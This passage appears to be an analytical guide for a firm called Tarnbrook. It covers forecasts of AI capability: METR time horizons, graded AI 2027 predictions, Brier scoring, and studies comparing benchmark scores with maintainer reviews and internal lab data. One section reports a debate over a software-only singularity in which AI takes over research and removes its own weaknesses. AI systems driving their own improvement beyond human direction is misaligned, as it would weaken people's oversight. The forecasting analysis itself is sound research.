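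Although hours are real units, time horizons don't seem to be proportional to capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719, so if they were proportional, one version update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computer to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. If so, steady improvement in a model would look exponential when measured in human hours.

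Lewis also suggests that the tests themselves could explain the acceleration of 2024. The ECI's benchmarks released from 2024 on distinguish between similar models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many test the reasoning that new models are good at. On METR's tasks, the trend bends at about the point where models move from very short tasks to longer ones, which probably also separate models more sharply. WeirdML, a single benchmark, shows no bend. The ECI and METR's chart might therefore share a distortion instead of confirming each other. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, because a real acceleration could produce the same pattern.

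The strongest reply is that a forecast can be useful without equal units. One reader commented on the essay that engineers list the outcomes they need to predict and the things they can measure, build a model that predicts the outcomes from the measurements, and keep checking it. Tarnbrook needs to know when a model will pass a particular threshold on its own repairs. For that, it doesn't matter whether going from two hours to four is the same amount of progress as going from four to eight. The choice of scale still affects the predicted date, as the difference between 22 and 49 hours showed, but the firm can test that choice on past data.

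Equal units wouldn't guarantee a good forecast either. Revenue is measured in equal units, and Lewis considers money perhaps the least bad measure. But another reader noted that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, its revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

This reply works only for thresholds that Tarnbrook can check, not for statements about capability in general. The weekly note can report that the time horizon doubled in 3.6 months, but not that AI became twice as capable.

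### How earlier forecasts turned out

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared it with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 a preliminary update put this at about 75%. The figure depends on the method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories already gave 75% in February. The group's members graded their own work, but they published every prediction and outcome in a spreadsheet and also cite a survey of forecasters about 2025.

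| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| Survey, the same by the end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | Too high |
| *AI 2027*, OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly low |
| Survey, combined revenue of leading AI companies | About half the outcome | About twice the forecast | Too low |
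| Cotra, January 2026, 50% horizon by the end of 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) | About 40 hours by September | Too low |
| Cotra, revised a few weeks later | Over 100 hours | About 40 hours measured so far | Possibly too high |

Cotra based the January forecast on the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised it to 24 in case the recent rate was faster. The range of 15 to 40 hours ran from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so Cotra gave a 40% chance that the outcome would fall outside it. An outcome near the top of the range would not make the forecast a bad one. Within weeks, however, Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours.

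A forum copy of Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* contains the revised guess of over 100 hours and a reason horizons might suddenly lengthen. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a project of many months is mostly a collection of smaller jobs. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by splitting them up. If Astra's 40-hour horizon in September kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best model would reach about 85 hours by the end of December. The revised guess may prove roughly right, though METR would have to publish the result first.

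Some expected jumps came late. ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought an 8-hour horizon by August 2025 was a serious possibility, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025 and about 210 days historically. Extrapolating from GPT-5's version 1.1 figure gives 13 hours for September 2026 at the historical rate and 27 hours at the 2025 rate. Both forecasts were too low, but the one using the 2025 rate was much closer.

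Forecasters who expected too much in 2025 sometimes expected too little in 2026, so Tarnbrook should ask for wider ranges rather than correct every forecast in the same direction.

### The dispute about 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the shift came from new data and a faster estimated doubling time. But Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon needed for such automation from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 was impressive. With a doubling time of four months, that judgment alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the dates but acknowledged that nobody knows which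 horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does.

The November revision was much bigger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. At that point, a lab would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they estimated that AI was speeding up progress there 1.7 times. They obtained several dates:

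| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that lab staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

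Several of these methods rely on METR's assessment or on what Anthropic and its staff report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The date moved later when the group also required its full model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. The group is still unsure why its earlier model failed to predict the acceleration.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo on 27 November. They disagree mainly about the "software-only singularity", in which AI systems get so much better at using a fixed supply of chips and data that each improvement speeds up the next, perhaps packing ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo thinks this is more than 50% likely within about three years. He expects AI to take over the research process first, probably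 in 2027, and then to remove its own remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do. Erdil puts the chance at 10–20% because he sees too little evidence that the loop would last that long. Research also needs real-world experiments and data, which better software may not supply quickly enough.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than their typical dates suggest. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. But Erdil still gives a roughly 20% chance of AI that outperforms every human expert before 2029, and both think governments need a plan for it. Erdil's dates have also moved earlier. In April 2025, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, or roughly 2045.

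Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, moved further, from most of a decade to possibly as early as 2027 and no later than 2030, largely because of AI's results on easily verified work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists how far such results carry over to messier work as one of the four biggest open questions in these forecasts.

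Tarnbrook needs a plan that would be tolerable whether or not Kokotajlo is right, so it doesn't have to decide who is right.

### Keeping scenarios and scoring them

A scenario is useful for planning if someone can later tell whether it happened. Tarnbrook could divide the possible results for September 2027 like this, with invented probabilities:

| Scenario | Longest 50% horizon of any model on sale by 30 September 2027, on TH2 | Probability | Effect on the plan |
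|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Under 230 hours | 30% | Hire the other 30 juniors |
| Recent pace | 230 to 700 hours | 50% | Hire only for work that tests can't check |
| Speed-up | Over 700 hours | 20% | Review the whole maintenance business |

The boundary of 230 hours is halfway between the two projections, 130 and 400, on a logarithmic scale. The probabilities add up to 100%, and the ranges leave no gaps. Because METR's results can be months late, the unit should use the result shown on METR's page on 31 December 2027, and cancel the question if METR has replaced TH2 or measured no leading model. As in the claim log, the unit should record any change of mind in a new dated row.

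The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far a probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. The table gives a 70% chance that the horizon will be at least 230 hours. If it is, the forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If it isn't, the forecast scores (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

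Under this formula, analysts get their best expected score by forecasting the probability they believe. An analyst who believes an event is 70% likely and forecasts 70% can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If the same analyst writes 90% to sound decisive, the expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%.

Published forecasts are harder to score. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November. If the group's reading of METR's assessment is correct, that forecast scores above 0.92, close to the worst possible. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3 times, in which case the forecast would score almost 0. OpenAI's warning that AI could greatly speed up its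 own development "as early as 2027" can't be scored because it includes no probability or definition of "greatly".

One score is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. For a forecaster who always gives 70% and is right 70% of the time, the average of 20 scores has a standard error of about 0.04, as large as the forecaster's advantage over always answering 50%. Showing that advantage reliably would take more than 80 independent forecasts, and forecasts about AI aren't independent, since a year of faster progress would affect most of them. The unit should therefore add five or six questions each quarter that resolve within three to six months, on subjects as different as prices, chip sales, release dates and the results of the private test.

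## Testing whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

A forecast of when a model will pass some threshold helps Tarnbrook only if the threshold corresponds to work that its engineers would otherwise have to do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR called the real-world meaning of benchmark scores in general unclear. Researchers have since compared test results with code reviews, working hours and records from inside the labs. AI has mostly done worse than its scores suggested, by a factor of two to more than a hundred, depending largely on what each comparison counts as success.

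### What a test leaves out

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before the repair. It writes a patch, and a program runs two sets of tests. One set failed before the original repair and must now pass, and the other passed before and must still pass. Epoch AI considers the setup realistic and estimates that only 5–10% of the tasks are faulty, but nobody reads the code when a patch is graded.

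The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the problem descriptions and tests came out of long exchanges between people, and that a test written for one fix may reject another that works just as well.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes five differences that METR itself listed between its tasks and real work. A program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few limit the use of a scarce resource, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment usually stays the same unless the model changes it. At Tarnbrook, a client may change its mind halfway through a repair, a colleague may be editing the same file, and one wrong database command can destroy patient records. METR also scored its tasks for messiness on 16 factors. None of the models it tested at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

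The weak results on METR's November judgment tasks fit this pattern. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said it was no surprise that models fall short on open-ended work.

### Code that passes the tests and fails the review

METR (2026) measured the difference for SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and decided whether they would merge each one or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

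Reviewers aren't consistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

On average, the models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of the problems. After the adjustment, the maintainers would have merged patches for about 32%, a gap of 24 points with a standard error of 2.7. So nearly half of the patches that passed the tests would have failed the review. Some broke other code or didn't solve the problem at all, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. Tarnbrook would notice that difference in every repair, but the test score doesn't measure it.

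The study probably understates what these models could do in practice. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review, and METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers also couldn't run their usual automatic checks. However, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier to pass.

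It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Tarnbrook could roughly halve a SWE-bench score from 2025 as a first correction, but it needs a new figure for current models.

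### From a slowdown to a speed-up

An AI-assisted fix that passes review may still have taken longer than one written by hand. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each of 246 real tasks to allow or forbid the use of AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports this result alongside METR's chart of steeply rising time horizons. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%.

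The best models at the time could already solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own, METR noted when it published the maintainers' verdicts. The slowdown seems less surprising if many of those solutions would have needed rewriting.

The 19% figure is out of date. In February 2026, METR reported that newer models do speed developers up materially. It also concluded that its trial design no longer worked.

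Some developers refused to take part, or kept particular tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk working without it. The remaining tasks were ones where AI helped less, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the speed-up measured in the raw data.

Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. Suppose an engineer supervises three agents and finishes three repairs in 90 minutes, when each repair would take an hour without AI. If each repair is recorded as taking 90 minutes, AI appears to slow the engineer down, although it has halved the total time.

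METR is changing the study and trying other methods, such as automatic analysis of agents' transcripts. Until it has a reliable new estimate, the claim log should record the direction of the effect and leave the size blank.

### What agents finish inside the labs

Data from inside the labs cover newer models and messier work. In its first report of such data, in September 2026, OpenAI said that agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. That figure measures effort and is weak evidence of results. OpenAI cautioned that the amount of code its teams write is easy to count but hard to interpret. Its researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but they had more computing power to run them on.

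Success rates are more useful. For the September report, OpenAI sorted tasks by the estimated time a human would need, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It revised the method for OpenAI's November report, whose main results EconoTimes gives:

| Estimated human time | Finished without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
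|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The average hides large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The summary of Udinmwen's article overstates the second result by saying that agents "fail 75%" of such coding tasks, because the other 75% also includes any task an agent finished after a hint from a researcher.

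Human help makes a big difference on long tasks. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, an unaided rate of 35% would mean that agents finished more than 70% of these tasks when researchers could step in. The method had changed by then, so this is only a rough guide. The unaided rate is more relevant to a firm that wants to leave agents running overnight. Tarnbrook's engineers would be sitting beside the agent, so the higher figure is closer to their situation.

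Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it said some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests a much larger effect. The labs may really differ, or Google may be setting a higher bar by asking about the whole research process.

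### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

Naam used the data from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do at work. Naam compared the length of task that models complete with 80% reliability:

| Compared with | Ratio to OpenAI's internal figure | Ratio to Google's |
|---|---|---|
| METR-style estimate for the same models | 33 | 41 |
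| Reconstruction of the leading models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

The internal horizons behind these ratios are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google (26.7 hours divided by 133 and 177). Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

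#### Checking the 12 minutes

OpenAI's two success rates for October allow a rough check with METR's formula. The logarithmic midpoints of the two bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The odds of success are 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, in the shorter band and 0.54 in the longer one. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the odds by 0.63, which corresponds to a slope of 0.66. The same calculation for March gives a slope of 1.

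| | OpenAI's work, March | OpenAI's work, October | METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra | Gap in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | About 40 hours | About 18 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 7 hours | More than 25 times |

So Naam's 12 minutes is plausible but unreliable, at least when calculated this way, because the shortest tasks in the table took two hours and the curve has to be extrapolated far below them.

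The claim about growth depends heavily on the choice of the 80% horizon, since the same data show rapid progress at 50%. Between March and October, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months on METR's chart. The 80% horizon rose by less than a third over the same period. Agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length and held down the 80% horizon.

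#### Measured and extrapolated values

Naam's METR figures are time horizons converted from ECI scores, not measured directly. The conversion seems to make little difference to the same-model comparison, since multiplying the 12-minute horizon by the ratio of 33 gives 6.6 hours, close to the rough estimate of 7 hours for Astra.

The figure of 26.7 hours for Astra's 80% horizon looks wrong. Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, so the slope in METR's formula would have to be 3.4, more than four times GPT-5's. The unit should record the ratios of 33 and 41 and ignore those of 133 and 177.

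Naam's article has an addendum on three objections. One is that the ECI may be the wrong index to convert, which the check above partly answers. Another is that Anthropic, whose internal data Naam mostly lacks, may be far ahead. Public models provide little support for that objection. Stewart reported in October that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Astra shared first place on the ECI, and that Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Anthropic's unreleased models could still be far ahead.

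The objection about impossible tasks matters more. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, such as making a bad idea work. Suppose a fifth of the tasks in each of OpenAI's bands were impossible. Agents would then have finished 58% and 44% of the possible ones, and their horizons would rise to 4.1 hours at a 50% success rate and 44 minutes at 80%. Both gaps would shrink to about tenfold. Impossible tasks lower the horizon most at high success rates, because if more than a fifth of all tasks can't be done, no agent can reach 80% at any task length.

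#### Whose hours?

The two sides may also be counting hours differently. METR counts the hours a newcomer to the project would need. When METR tried tasks from its own codebase, its engineers finished them 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders it had timed, according to Witkin.

OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If that means a researcher who knows the code, a 2.2-hour task at OpenAI could be an 11- to 40-hour task on METR's scale, which would explain most or all of the gap at 50%. If it means a newcomer, familiarity with the code would explain none of the gap. The dispute can't be settled until OpenAI says which it means or lets somebody time a sample of the tasks.

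The kind of work matters about as much as whether it is done in a test or a workplace. If OpenAI's monitoring and model-running tasks were equally long, the difference between 79% and 25% would amount to a 39-fold difference in horizon at October's slope. Any single ratio between METR's chart and "real work" is an average over differences of that size.

### Whether the chart is still usable

Witkin goes further than Naam and argues that METR's chart "cannot be saved". METR recruited its human testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts and had about three successful attempts per task. It paid testers by the hour, so most earned more by working slowly, despite bonuses for speed. Their times also included reading instructions, which took up between 25% and 75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. About a third of the tasks in METR's main collection had public solutions that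 models could have seen in training.

These are good reasons to distrust the hours. Witkin argues that they also cast doubt on the growth rate, because experts may have a greater advantage on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the true trend flatter. ErnestScribbler later reanalysed the data and found the growth rate stable under most errors in the human times, but couldn't test for this kind of error. Witkin was also writing about the original set of tasks, and METR has since added longer and more open-ended ones.

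One reader of the essay defended the chart by arguing that the steady trend matters more than the exact hours. Another said the chart clearly contained some information and asked critics for a checkable prediction of how far the results would fail to generalise. METR has partly tested whether they generalise by measuring other fields, where it found similar exponential growth from different starting levels. That is a reason for Tarnbrook to take the level from its own records and treat METR's growth rate as a hypothesis about Tarnbrook's work.

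### What Tarnbrook can measure itself

Epoch AI offers a small example to follow. It tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate a success rate, but they can show what kind of mistake makes a result unusable.

Tarnbrook's private test set will show which repairs a model can complete. To find out how much engineering time that saves, the firm needs a trial with engineers at work. It can use METR's difficulties as a guide to designing one. The head of maintenance should draw the repairs from the ordinary queue, so that nobody can hold back the ones that suit AI. The weeks in which each engineer works with AI should be chosen at random. The unit should count finished repairs per hour worked, because that measure stays meaningful however many agents are running. If an engineer's weekly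 output normally varies by about 40%, detecting a 20% saving in time takes roughly 50 engineer-weeks with AI and 50 without, which ten engineers could complete in ten weeks.

| Measure | How to count it | The assumption it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | All hours per finished repair, including instructions and review | A finished task saves its full length |
| Acceptance rate | Share of test-passing repairs that a reviewer merges unchanged | Passing the tests is enough |
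| Rework rate | Share that needs changes, before merging or within 60 days, and the hours spent | Accepted code is finished code |
| Failures | Faults that reach a client, with the cost of each | All errors cost the same |

Reviewers should assess both AI and human repairs without knowing which are which. Maintainers who reviewed patches for METR rejected almost a third of the human-written ones that their own projects had merged, so an AI acceptance rate means little without a human rate for comparison. Engineers' estimates of how much time they save can't replace this test, because the developers in METR's trial badly misjudged their own speed.

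The measures might correct an expectation based on a benchmark, as in this example with invented numbers. Tarnbrook has 100 repairs that each take an engineer an hour, and a model passes the automatic tests on 80 of them. Reviewers merge only 48 of those 80 unchanged, send back 20 for small corrections and reject 12, so the model saves less than the 80 hours a manager might expect from the test results.

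| Work that remains | Repairs | Engineer hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions, 5 minutes each | 100 | 8.3 |
| Reviewing, 15 minutes each | 80 | 20.0 |
| Correcting, 20 minutes each | 20 | 6.7 |
| Doing by hand what the model failed or reviewers rejected | 32 | 32.0 |
| Fixing faults found by clients, 6 hours each | 2 | 12.0 |
| Total | | 79.0 |

The saving is 21 hours, about a quarter of what the manager expected. The two faults, beyond those that engineers' own repairs would have caused, took more time than all 20 corrections. If hour-long repairs make up 40% of the group's work, a 21% saving on them frees about 8% of its time, the equivalent of 29 of its 350 engineers, which the head of maintenance can compare with a plan to hire 60.

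When a new model arrives, the unit can use the old ratios for a first estimate. If the new model passes the tests on 90 repairs and reviewers still merge 60% of those without changes, Tarnbrook should expect 54 such merges. It should then check a sample, because a better model may also write cleaner code or make mistakes that are harder to spot.

The firm should also sort its results by length of repair and calculate its own 50% and 80% horizons, as in the check on OpenAI's data. If METR's figure stays at about ten times Tarnbrook's across three successive models, METR's growth rate is a fair guide to progress on the firm's own work. If the ratio keeps rising, Tarnbrook should extrapolate only from its own results, even though there will be fewer of them.
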